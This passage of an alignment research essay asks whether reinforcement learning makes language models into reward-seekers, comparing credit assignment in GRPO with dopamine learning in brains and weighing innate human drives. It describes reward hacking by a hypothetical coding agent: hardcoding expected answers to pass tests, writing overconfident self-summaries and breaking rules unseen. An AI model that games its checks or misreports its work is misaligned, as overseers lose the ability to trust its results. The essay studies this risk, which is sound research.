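One objection is that these comparisons leave out pretraining, which is most of a language model's training. Olmo's pretraining text contained about 5.9 trillion tokens, and the largest collections behind other open models contain between 15 and 40 trillion. A child hears roughly 100 million words by about age 12, according to the LessWrong post, which takes the figure from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on a child-sized amount of language. Extrapolating from Gilkerson and colleagues' measurements of the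 speech around infants and toddlers gives a lower figure, in the tens of millions. By either estimate, the largest models train on hundreds of thousands of times as much language as a child hears.

But pretraining teaches a network to predict tokens, without any reward. Pretraining on 40 trillion tokens therefore adds nothing directly to optimization intensity, though it may shape the network's motives in other ways.

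People also learn mostly by prediction, or at least from information that isn't reward. The post estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, which adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. Forty trillion tokens contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, a fifteenth as much. On this view, the child gets plenty of data, most of it in forms other than text.

Byrnes objected in the comments that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are basically as intelligent as anyone else, so the volume of sensory data can't be central to human intelligence. He also pointed out that many leading models train on images, which the comparison leaves out. These are good reasons not to treat a bit from the eye as equal to a bit of text. Even so, reward is a tiny part of what either learner takes in. If a sighted person gets as much as 3 bits of reward a second, their eyes still supply about 4 million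 times as much information. In the original Olmo run, pretraining supplied about 15 million times as much information as the rewards did, using Ord's figure of 3 bits per token.

So the data-scale reply fails. The amount of text networks train on doesn't show that they learn more from reward than people do, and their limited reward feedback doesn't distinguish them from people either.

A more radical reply is that training shouldn't be compared to a human lifetime. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares training to evolution, and human learning to what a model picks up from the text it is given while its weights stay fixed. Evolution and pretraining are both slow and use an enormous amount of data to produce something that then learns quickly. The analogy works fairly well for pretraining but less well for reinforcement learning, which changes the same network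 that acted.

### How far does reinforcement learning move a network?

Reinforcement learning can also be measured by how much it changes the network, and it usually doesn't change the weights much. The larger Olmo model received more than 650,000 updates in pretraining and 750 in reinforcement learning. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 300 times lower in reinforcement learning than at its peak in pretraining.

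Several experiments suggest that the necessary change can be very small. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed noticeably. Rounding may explain part of this, since computers often store weights at low precision and a tiny change can disappear. But it can't explain why reinforcement learning can work with LoRA, a method that leaves all the original weights unchanged.

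LoRA freezes the network and trains a small addition to it. For a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the smallest such addition has *d* + *k* adjustable numbers instead of *d* × *k*. If both are 4,096, that is about 8,000 numbers instead of 17 million. John Schulman of Thinking Machines showed in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that reinforcement learning with LoRA can do as well as reinforcement learning on the whole network. Hernandez (2025) goes through Schulman's explanation, which again relies on counting bits. In training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, the rewards supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA addition to an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to store that information.

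The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) goes further. It first trains a model by reinforcement learning with no limit on the size of the change, then trains a second version to imitate the first using so few adjustable numbers that they fit into a few kilobytes. By comparison, a model with 8 billion weights takes up around 16 gigabytes.

One can also measure how much training changes a network's responses to the same prompts. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate correct answers. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning usually changed the model's responses less and preserved more of its other abilities. They explain that the model learns from its own attempts, so among the many ways to solve a task, it tends to find one close to what it already does.

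A small change to the weights can still greatly change what a model can do. On a test of following precise instructions that it had not trained on, the larger Olmo model scored 34% before reinforcement learning, 48% after the original run, and 68% after the extension. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* came from a similar extension of the smaller model, with 1,850 further updates. Its instruction following and safety improved, and its reasoning stayed about the same. Developers have also loosened one of the restraints that kept changes to the weights small. Neither Ettinger and colleagues nor Khatri and colleagues used the common penalty for straying too far from the earlier model.

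No comparable figures exist for a brain, so we can't say whether reward changes a person more than it changes a network. Even a small change to a network's weights could change its motive. The coding agent that wants the date function to work and the one that wants the grader's approval share nearly all their knowledge, and they may differ in very few weights. If reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the pretrained network, then when both agents score equally well, training should tend to produce the one that network already resembles more. When aiming at the grader scores higher, the extra reward favours the second agent, and a small change in weights may be enough to produce it.

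## Is credit assignment more precise in networks than in brains?

If a small change to the weights can alter a network's motive, it matters how well training finds the right weights to change. This involves both structural credit assignment, which is deciding which connections or weights were responsible for an outcome, and temporal credit assignment, which is deciding which earlier actions or thoughts were responsible. Networks assign structural credit more precisely than brains do, although brains may be less crude than neuroscientists long assumed. The usual way of training language models assigns temporal credit very crudely, and people often do better. It also isn't obvious that more precise credit assignment makes reward-seeking more likely.

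### How training finds the responsible weights

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses some version of the policy gradient, a formula for changing the weights so that average reward rises. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO from it. Without a discount for delayed rewards, which this kind of training usually omits, the formula is

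∇*J*(θ) = E[ Σₜ *A*ₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ]

- θ stands for all the network's weights, and *J*(θ) is the average reward the network earns with those weights.
- ∇, the gradient, is a list with one number for each weight. Each number gives the rate at which a quantity would rise if that weight rose slightly.
- *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, meaning the prompt and all the tokens so far, and *a*ₜ is the action, meaning the next token.
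- π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the policy, the probability that the network chooses that token in that situation.
- *A*ₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the token was than the network's average from the same situation.
- Σₜ adds up the tokens in an attempt, and E averages over attempts.

For each token, the formula multiplies the change that would make the token more likely by the token's advantage, a measure of how good it was, so a negative advantage makes the token less likely.

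Backpropagation computes the ∇ log π part. In a chain of two connections with weights of 3 and 0.5, an input of 2 becomes 6 after the first connection and 3 after the second. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, while raising the second by the same amount raises the output by 0.06, so the second weight has six times as much influence. Backpropagation finds both effects by working backwards from the output. The first weight's influence depends on the second weight because the first connection's output passes through the second connection.

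In one backward pass, training software calculates how each of billions of weights affected the probability of a token. The result is exact for small changes to the weights, but it doesn't show whether the token helped to earn the reward. Training relies on the advantage to estimate that, and this estimate is imprecise.

### One score for thousands of tokens

GRPO turns each attempt's distance from the group's average reward into a single advantage. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, it divides that distance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

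*A* = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

When two of the coding agent's eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A successful attempt might contain the idea that solved the problem, a false start and a lot of filler, and all of it gets +1.73. Sound reasoning in an attempt that failed because of a typing mistake gets −0.58. The size of the update can still vary from token to token, but *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that this variation doesn't reflect what each action contributed. In Turner's pizza example, a passing thought about reward gets only part of the credit, whereas under GRPO it would get the same advantage as the rest of the attempt.

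This can work because training compares attempts. The table shows how much training makes a thought more or less likely overall, assuming each occurrence affects the weights equally.

| Attempts in which the thought occurs | Total push |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0 |
| Both successes, no failures | +3.46 |
| Both successes, one failure | +2.89 |
| One success, no failures | +1.73 |
| One failure, no successes | −0.58 |

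A thought that has no effect on the outcome still gets +1.73 when it occurs in a success. But at this pass rate, it will occur in three failures for every success, so the pushes will cancel out on average.

That can take a great many attempts. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) divides each token's update into a part for its own contribution and a part for those of all the other tokens. The second part is noise, and in a long attempt it can be much larger than the first.

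Long attempts are now common. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, reports that answers to hard mathematics problems are often 10,000 to 30,000 tokens long. In one set-up for testing software agents, an average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes a bad mistake on turn 3 and does everything right afterwards, the good turns get the same penalty as the mistake. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower than with a single turn. Some agents trained this way end up repeating themselves, because training doesn't distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

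Mishra and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems, using groups of two, four and eight attempts, and measured how each group changed the weights in parts of the network. With every group size, the changes lay mostly along about two independent directions. Larger groups gave better estimates of those directions but added few new ones. So one group of attempts gives training only very coarse guidance about how to adjust the network's billions of weights.

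### Starting again from the same point

The coding agent makes all eight attempts from an identical start, with the same weights, the same instructions and no memory of the other seven. If two attempts turn out differently, the difference must come from what happened after they began. No person has this advantage. A musician practising the same bar comes fairly close, but remembers the last try and is a little more tired. Someone who fails a job interview can't go back and answer differently.

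If a hiker takes the ridge path on dry days and the valley path on wet days, and always gets home safely, a record of only the path and the outcome can't show whether choosing the ridge generally makes the hiker safer. The valley could be dangerous on dry days, or the ridge could be dangerous on wet ones, and the record would fit either case. Zhang proves a general version of this point. But if an experimenter can restore the same situation, try two different actions and keep everything afterwards comparable, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of what the choice contributed.

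GRPO restores only the beginning of the task, so it compares whole attempts. Trainers can also restart from the middle. Suppose 2 out of 8 continuations pass when started just before a step, and 6 out of 8 pass when started just after it. The step raised the estimated chance of success from 25% to 75%, so its credit is +0.5. *OPPO* (2026) treats this change in expected reward as the ideal advantage for a single token. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, estimates these chances by running extra continuations, which takes a lot of additional computation. Restarting midway is also harder for agents that use websites or talk to people, because trainers often can't restore the outside world to its earlier state.

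Restarts also let an agent learn from fatal mistakes. In the discussion under his *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Byrnes compares an animal with an agent that plays Atari games. If the agent misjudges its surroundings and falls into a snake pit, it starts again with better weights, whereas an animal that makes the same mistake may not survive to learn from it.

### Scores for individual steps

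A more common refinement is to score each step of the work. A process reward model is a network that does this, and Zhang treats it as a form of credit assignment. The Math-Shepherd method produced training data for one such model by running several continuations from each step of a solution and labelling the step correct if enough of them reached the right answer. Reinforcement learning can then use these scores. In one version of GRPO, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow.

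Better credit assignment seems to help. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use a reward model's internal gradients to decide how much each token should count. Their method beat GRPO in all four settings they tried.

Scoring each step also creates new ways to score well without doing the task. Suppose one solution has three good steps worth 0.9 each, for a total of 2.7. Another has one bad step worth 0.1 and ten harmless but useless steps worth 0.9 each, for a total of 9.1. Training on the total favours padding. The PURE method instead values a solution by its worst remaining step, which gives the good solution 0.9 and the padded one 0.1. But any method that uses step scores depends on a grader that can misjudge steps. Training can then assign credit more precisely while more often rewarding something other than the intended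 task.

### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

The brain seems to get a form of step-by-step credit from its own predictions. The standard theory uses the temporal-difference error, which reinforcement learning researchers also use to train networks:

δₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

Here *V*(*s*ₜ) is the reward the learner expects from its current situation onwards, *r*ₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives next, and *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) is the reward the learner expects after that. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error δₜ is positive when things turn out better than expected.

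Suppose you are waiting for a pizza and expect 5 units of reward, because the kitchen sometimes runs out. When the waiter comes out with your order, your expectation rises to 8. If γ is 1, the error is 0 + 8 − 5 = +3, even though you haven't eaten anything. If the pizza then gives you 8 units, the error at the first bite is 8 + 0 − 8 = 0. If the waiter instead takes it to another table and your expectation drops to 2, the error is 0 + 2 − 8 = −6.

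Over many evenings, the positive error moves back to earlier events, such as ordering or deciding to go out, so these steps earn credit before the meal arrives. On the standard account, the brain therefore assigns credit over time better than GRPO does. Some language-model training uses the same idea. PPO, an algorithm used to train ChatGPT, trains a second network to predict reward and calculates an advantage for each token from the prediction errors. GRPO saves computation by leaving that network out.

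According to this theory, the brain signals the error with dopamine, a chemical that certain cells release across large areas. The signal changes connections that were recently active. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes how activity can leave an eligibility trace, a temporary mark on a connection that in some cases lasts several seconds. If dopamine arrives before the mark fades, the connection changes. A connection that was active just before a reward can therefore change even if it didn't help produce the reward. Mark Harnett of MIT says this kind of learning works but is inefficient, because all the neurons and connections get basically one signal.

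### Why a shared signal is slow

Byrnes compares the two kinds of feedback to a teacher's comments on an essay. A reward is like "That essay was bad", while the error signal in backpropagation is more like "That essay was bad; next time try using shorter paragraphs", because it includes a direction for improvement.

The problem gets worse as a network grows. Suppose that 100 units each vary their output slightly at random, and then all receive the same score. The score mixes each unit's effect with the effects of the 99 others, so working out which way a unit should change requires comparing its variations with the score over many trials. With 1,000 units, it takes more trials to average out the effects of the others.

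Werfel, Xie and Seung (2005), in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, compared learning speeds in a simple network with one layer of connections. When training varied the outputs in this way, learning was slower than ordinary gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs. When it varied the weights instead, learning was slower again by a factor equal to the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, varying the outputs would be 100 times slower than gradient descent, and varying the weights 100,000 times slower. The researchers warn that the results depend on the problem, so extending them to the brain's trillions of connections wouldn't give a meaningful number.

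Language models face a similar problem with tokens. Backpropagation greatly reduces the noise by making it depend on the number of tokens rather than the number of weights, but a low reward for a whole essay still doesn't show which paragraphs were bad.

The brain's signal may also be less uniform than "broadcast" suggests. *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks in which few neurons received direct feedback. Letting an error signal spread locally, so that its strength varied from place to place, improved learning on three tasks.

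### Do brains approximate backpropagation?

*The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, says backpropagation is famously implausible as a way for brains to learn. One reason is that correcting the first weight in the chain of two connections requires knowing the second, and a connection in the brain has no obvious access to the strength of another connection further along.

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagation and the brain*, argue that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, might get round this problem. Its neurons have many feedback connections, which could nudge the activity of earlier neurons towards a better result. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without the nudge could serve as an approximate error signal for that neuron.

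In O'Reilly's related theory, the difference arises over time. The cortex first settles into a pattern that reflects a prediction, and about a tenth of a second later into one that reflects what happened. A connection strengthens if activity rises between the two and weakens if activity falls. O'Reilly supports this with an experiment by Jang and colleagues on pairs of connected neurons outside the living brain. Raising the stimulation from 25 to 50 pulses a second halfway through strengthened the connection, and lowering it from 50 to 25 weakened it. A steady 50 pulses a second produced no lasting change, although it involved the most activity. These results fit the theory well, but they concern single connections and don't show that the whole cortex learns this way. O'Reilly calls his conclusion deliberately provocative.

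More direct evidence comes from mice. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) linked eight to ten neurons in each mouse to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of these neurons turned the stripes towards a target angle, and activity in the other group turned them away. The mouse got a sugary reward when the stripes reached the target. The researchers had chosen how each neuron affected the stripes, so they knew exactly how its activity should change to earn the reward.

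The signals in the neurons' outer branches, where feedback is likely to arrive, went in opposite directions for the two groups, whereas a single shared signal should have affected both in the same way. The researchers saw this in all six mice, and suppressing these signals in other mice disrupted learning. The signals were faint, however. The researchers could use them to predict with 57% accuracy whether a trial would succeed, compared with 50% by guessing. It's also unclear whether the signals change connections or only affect activity at that moment.

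This is a problem for the view that the brain learns from reward only through a broadcast. O'Reilly's theory is less of a problem for that view, because the theory is about learning to predict. A brain could be very good at correcting its predictions, much as a language model is in pretraining, and still be imprecise about which connections led to a reward.

Tracing credit back through time is even harder for a brain. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that a neuron would have to keep a record of its activity at many earlier moments and use it to correct its connections. They suspect that the cortex relies on approximations such as eligibility traces. The software that trains an artificial network stores or recalculates the earlier activity.

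### Working out the cause after one try

People can identify the cause of an outcome by remembering and reasoning, without needing repeated trials to adjust their synapses. If a cake comes out flat and you remember that you forgot the baking powder, you don't need to bake more cakes to learn what went wrong. You can even assign credit years later, when you find out that a colleague's recommendation got you a job.

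Experimental evidence on how well people assign credit is more mixed. Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2024), in *Credit Assignment*, compared people with several learning models on a task of finding goals in a grid, with feedback only after a series of moves. The model that best matched people's performance gave equal credit to every decision, which is roughly what GRPO does. Models that used temporal-difference learning started more slowly than people but eventually overtook them. No model fully explained human behavior. People used the grid's layout to understand the task and acted strategically from the start, but they explored less and stuck with worse solutions.

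A language model can reason about causes too. When a test fails, the coding agent can read the error message, find the mistake and fix it. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, that diagnosis doesn't determine which tokens get credit. If the agent then passes, the tokens that made the mistake and the tokens that corrected it all get +1.73.

People can use good causal reasoning to learn what a grader rewards instead of how to do the task well. A pupil who gets a high mark for a weak essay may work out from that one mark that the teacher likes long quotations. A learner with cruder credit assignment might have needed hundreds of trials to learn the same thing.

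### Why brains may keep reward away from perception

Precise learning from reward could be harmful if it applied to the whole brain. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines a man called Ned whose brain uses backpropagation whenever something very bad happens, changing every connection to make the event less likely in future. Ned goes camping in the outback, hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

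Some of the changes are useful, such as making Ned less keen to camp there again. But he will also be less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system will be less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider. All of these changes reduce the chance of another bad signal, but the last two are wishful thinking and leave Ned in more danger from spiders.

Byrnes argues that brains avoid this by using different learning signals in different places. Basic perception learns by predicting sensory input, while reward trains the parts that choose actions and plans. Byrnes says the regions that calculate reward hardly learn at all, because otherwise they might learn to signal success whatever happened.

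Even choosing actions may take more than one signal. A young songbird needs to learn which movements produce a good song, so the part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward when the song is better. But the bird most needs to practise when it sings badly, so the part that decides how to spend the day needs nearly the opposite signal. Byrnes cites research suggesting that songbird brains use separate signals for the two jobs.

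Reinforcement learning usually applies one reward to a whole language model, including the weights it uses to interpret its situation. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier post objected that this works fine, since Atari agents learn to see and act from the game score alone. Byrnes replied that the score comes from outside the agent. An agent that mistakes a snake pit for solid ground loses points, which corrects the mistake. The danger arises when the reward depends on the learner's own interpretation, as when a student feels good about a report card because they read it as straight As.

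A coding agent is safe from this kind of wishful thinking while a program runs its code and checks the results, but less safe if the grader relies on the agent's own summary of its work. An agent that wrongly believes it has handled every date format may write a more convincing summary than one that has noticed that it missed one. Training would then reward the false belief, and the agent would be a reward hacker even though it is not a reward-seeker.

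### Does precision favour reward-seeking?

Byrnes writes that a single reward signal would be fine if developers could shape an AI system's motives "with surgical precision", because they could make the system want exactly what they intended. He doubts that they will manage it, but the hypothetical case shows that precise training leads to reward-seeking only if the rewards push in that direction.

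Suppose the coding agent passes its tests after long reasoning about months and sort order, which includes one remark about what the grader probably checks. If the remark had no effect on the code, perfect credit assignment would ignore it and strengthen the reasoning about dates. GRPO would give the remark the same advantage of +1.73 as the rest of the response. In this case, better credit assignment would make the agent think about the grader less.

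Perfect credit assignment would have the opposite effect if the remark had led the agent to copy the expected answers into the function. It would then strengthen the thought about the grader more than anything else in the attempt, because that thought caused the success. So precision supports the argument from intensity only where thinking about reward leads to more reward.

Crude credit assignment can also find such an advantage if there are enough attempts. Suppose the agent thinks about the grader in half its attempts, and this raises its pass rate from 25% to 27%. After about 1,900 attempts, the expected difference in pass rate between the two halves equals the typical difference due to chance. After about 7,700, it is twice the typical chance difference. A run as long as the larger Olmo model's original one, which had 768,000 attempts, could reinforce a two-point advantage without identifying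 which tokens mattered, provided the same way of thinking helped across many tasks.

Even if thinking about the grader gives no advantage, training might still settle on one way of thinking. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified planning problem, policy-gradient training with pass-or-fail rewards is equivalent to training the network to imitate its own successes, whatever they contain. In the paper's experiments, a small network trained to find paths between points kept giving less varied answers even after it had solved every training problem. If motives behave like these paths, training could gradually eliminate one of two aims that earn the same reward. Which one survives would depend partly on chance and partly on how common each was at the start.

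## Do innate drives explain why people are not reward-seekers?

What a learner wants at the start may matter as much as how intensely it learns, and people are born wanting some things. A baby likes milk and warmth before it has had time to learn much from either. Some researchers think these innate drives explain most of the difference between people and reward-seekers. They think people care about food, children and friends because evolution built them that way, and that more intense learning from reward would not have changed this.

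The claim that innate drives explain why people are not reward-seekers can mean two things. The genome may specify a rich reward function, under which eating when hungry feels good and a friend's disapproval feels bad. People then learn from those rewards to care about particular foods and friends, much as a network learns from its grader. Or the genome may supply some motives directly, so that a parent's love for a child, for example, owes little to reward. Human motives are still evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a mind if people learn them from rich rewards, but much weaker evidence if the most important ones are built in.

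### How much of human motivation comes from reward?

Christiano argued for built-in motives in the discussion of Turner's pizza essay. He wrote that people don't appear to be purely reinforcement learners, and that other processes in their brains seem to have a massive effect on their goals. His examples were people's desire for their children to succeed and their fear of death. The details of both seem to fit badly with the theory that every desire comes from learning on an innate reward. Fear of death is hard to explain with that theory because nobody learns it by dying, though people might learn it from pain, near misses and other people's grief.

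Byrnes replied that it isn't clear what "purely" means here. The code for a reinforcement learning agent that plans also contains parts that predict the agent's observations, calculate the reward and move information around, and programmers still call the whole thing a reinforcement learning agent. Brains have extra parts too, such as the circuit that regulates heart rate, which Byrnes believes the genome specifies in detail because anyone who had to learn this by trial and error would die. But he thinks the innate reward function has an outsized influence, though not the only one, on the goals people end up with. He calls this a conjecture and expects the psychologist Steven Pinker to object strongly. Evolutionary psychologists generally reject the idea that the mind has a few basic rewards, such as food and sex, and one general-purpose way of learning from them.

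*The heritability of human values*, a critique from behaviour genetics, argues among other things that the theory of human values Turner developed with Quintin Pope wrongly implies that genes shape brains mostly before birth. A commenter replied that an innate reward function can change as the body develops, as when sex drive rises at puberty. A motive that reliably appears in the teenage years is therefore compatible with both the theory and the critique. Such changes also mean that nobody learns from one fixed reward function for a whole life, whereas a network's graders often stay the same throughout a training run.

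### What can the genome specify?

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that most human motives are not built in. Suppose developers want an AI system to value trees. They might try to write a program that counts the trees in the system's model of the world. But before training, nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Turner argues that the genome has the same limitation because it is fixed before the brain has learned anything. It therefore can't specify a circuit that finds the learned concept of death and triggers fear whenever a person thinks about it.

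The genome can use signals from the senses because they arrive in predictable places. For instance, it could specify a circuit that takes input from the eyes and releases reward at the sight of a cute face. Turner concludes that the genome mostly specifies a learning system and some fairly simple rewards and reflexes, and that people learn the rest.

Turner thinks no innate circuit can detect certain thoughts, such as those about one's family or about manipulating one's own reward (wireheading). If this is right, evolution can't have given people a specific aversion to wireheading, and whatever keeps them from it must have come from ordinary rewards, simple reflexes and learning.

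Turner points out that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. This counts against the idea that concepts tend to form in the same relative places in every brain, so that a circuit could simply look there. Turner originally put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect such thoughts below 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

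These estimates look too low if evolution can use rough cues that work only at the right moment. One commenter on Turner's essay called this proxy matching and gave imprinting as an example. A gosling needs only a circuit that responds to something large and moving nearby soon after hatching. It can then learn what that thing looks like, without an innate concept of its mother. The cue is usually right, but goslings sometimes imprint on people, a mistake one would expect from a crude cue.

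Another commenter argued that evolution built systems for regulating the body long before it built large brains. Even organisms without nerve cells look for food and avoid danger. A newer brain could therefore receive a signal such as hunger from the older systems and learn for itself which objects make the hunger go away. As someone pointed out in reply, it is harder to see how this would help produce love for one's family.

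### How strong is the evidence from people?

Christiano and Turner tried to quantify this disagreement in a thread on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of Ngo's brief posts. Ngo had written that he expected reward to be a hard goal for AI systems to learn, by analogy with people, who care very little about the connections between their brains' reward centres and everything else. Turner defended the comparison with people, and Christiano called it "incredibly weak evidence".

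Turner argued that people do a lot of reinforcement learning and yet care about many things in the world besides reward. In Turner's view, this would be less likely if reinforcement learners usually came to care about reward than if they usually came to care about other things. Christiano accepted that this is evidence for the second possibility, but thought it hardly changes the odds.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

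new odds = old odds × *P*(people care about the world | learners usually care about other things) / *P*(people care about the world | learners usually care about reward)

Turner put the bottom probability at about 0.2, which he described as slightly more surprising than getting heads twice in a row. If the top probability is 0.8, the odds that reinforcement learners usually care about things other than reward then rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Christiano thought the bottom probability was fairly high, because evolution selected people for caring about the world and could favour particular kinds of reinforcement learning and add plenty of other machinery. If the bottom probability is 0.7, the odds rise by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14.

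| Chance that people would care about the world even if reinforcement learners usually care about reward | Change in the odds | Probability for someone who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 4 | 80% |
| 0.4 | × 2 | 67% |
| 0.7 | × 1.14 | 53% |
| 0.8 | none | 50% |

Christiano also gave a ceiling of 1.25 for the update, but this doesn't follow from the assumption he stated. He assumed that the top probability was 80%, then wrote the fraction upside down, with the 80% on the bottom. Since no probability can exceed 1, that fraction can't exceed 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. This limits how far the evidence could favour the view that reinforcement learners usually care about reward, but the update in Turner's direction still grows without bound as the original bottom probability approaches zero. The ceiling would be correct if the 80% were that bottom probability, the chance that people care about the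 world even though reinforcement learners usually care about reward. Christiano was arguing that this chance is high, so he may have swapped the two conditions.

The disagreement is therefore about the bottom probability, and in particular about whether evolution would have selected against people who cared only about reward. Turner imagined someone in an ancestral environment who wants only the pleasant feelings that come from eating bread, having sex, gaining power and watching the birth of a son. Doing those things may well be the best way to get the feelings, so it isn't obvious that this person would leave fewer descendants. The person might prefer shortcuts, such as masturbation, to having children, but many people enjoy masturbation and evolution hasn't removed it. The person might also lose friends, because people can often tell when someone is only using them, but anyone who loves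 the feeling of having friends has good reason to look after those friends.

Vivek Hebbar asked whether such a person would die for their children when this would help their genes to spread. Turner thought probably not, though he could invent reasons why they might, such as having learned that sacrifice brings status. He counted the example as perhaps one bit (a factor of two) of evidence against his position. If that doubles the probability in the denominator from 0.2 to 0.4, the update falls from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2.

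Turner's argument about the genome also affects which probability is more plausible. If no innate circuit can detect thoughts about one's children, evolution had few ways to make people care about their children directly, which makes Turner's low probability more plausible than Christiano's. Christiano's is more plausible if evolution overcame this limitation.

Innate machinery could also push people toward reward. Christiano, the commenter mentioned earlier, suspected that other systems in the brain make people care about reward more than their reinforcement learning alone would.

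### How a brain might reward a thought

Byrnes has proposed a way around the limitation. He divides the brain into two parts, which an article in the magazine Asterisk describes for general readers. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world and makes plans. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards. The steering subsystem also has its own crude sensory processing, including a structure that can respond to faces, movement and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

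If you make a mistake in front of a scientist you admire, you feel ashamed. The shame comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) calls this a symbol grounding problem. The problem is to explain how simple innate circuits can respond correctly to learned concepts.

His answer is that some innate circuits respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and gentle touch, and together they produce a signal that another person is present. A detector learns to predict this signal from activity in the cortex. When a girl is with her sister, the detector learns to associate the activity representing her sister with the signal. Later, it can trigger the same signal when her sister is away and the girl is only thinking about her.

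According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, this signal also briefly draws attention away from the girl's own bodily feelings. If her cortex represents pain at that moment, the steering subsystem can treat it as her sister's pain. She then gets an unpleasant feeling if she likes her sister and possibly a pleasant one if she doesn't, so Byrnes calls this the compassion / spite circuit.

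If the detector learned all the time, it would gradually learn that the girl's thoughts about her absent sister don't predict a person, because no face or voice accompanies them. Byrnes therefore suggests in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the detector learns only when the innate cues are present. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses a simpler example to explain why this helps. The genome can specify a circuit that makes seeing a large spider unpleasant, but it can't directly specify one for knowing that a spider is nearby but out of sight. If the bad feeling came only from seeing spiders, you could feel better by closing your eyes, and you would eventually learn to do that. But if a detector generalises from seeing spiders to thinking about them, and the thought itself feels bad,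 closing your eyes doesn't help.

Some neuroscience findings fit Byrnes's theory. The Asterisk article cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many specialised instructions there. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a brain region that learns associations. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to errors when a bird practises alone, but the brain suppresses these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. None of these findings tests the person detector itself, and the article says the details of the theory are far from validated.

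### Why cheating in secret can feel bad

Rewards that depend on a person's thoughts would change which actions are rewarding when nobody is watching. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines being offered a button that would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, so far away that nobody would ever find out. He would refuse, and he thinks reward is part of the reason. Thinking about the aliens' suffering would cause him displeasure as real as that of stubbing his toe, even though his innate circuits have never responded to an alien.

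He compares this with an AI system in training that sometimes breaks rules without getting caught. Its reward depends only on what the grader can detect, so undetected rule-breaking doesn't lower the reward, and training reinforces the habit. The coding agent from earlier sections is in this position. If it writes the expected answers into its date function and the tests pass, the grader returns 1. A boss might give a human programmer the same praise for doing this, but the programmer would also feel ashamed afterward.

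Innate drives may bring people's reward closer to the things people are supposed to care about. A policy aimed at reward then has fewer chances to score higher than a policy aimed at those things, as in the slower case of the toy model, where the two policies' rewards rarely differed. If secret betrayals usually feel bad, people could be in a similar situation, and would remain less reward-seeking than a network even with equally intense training.

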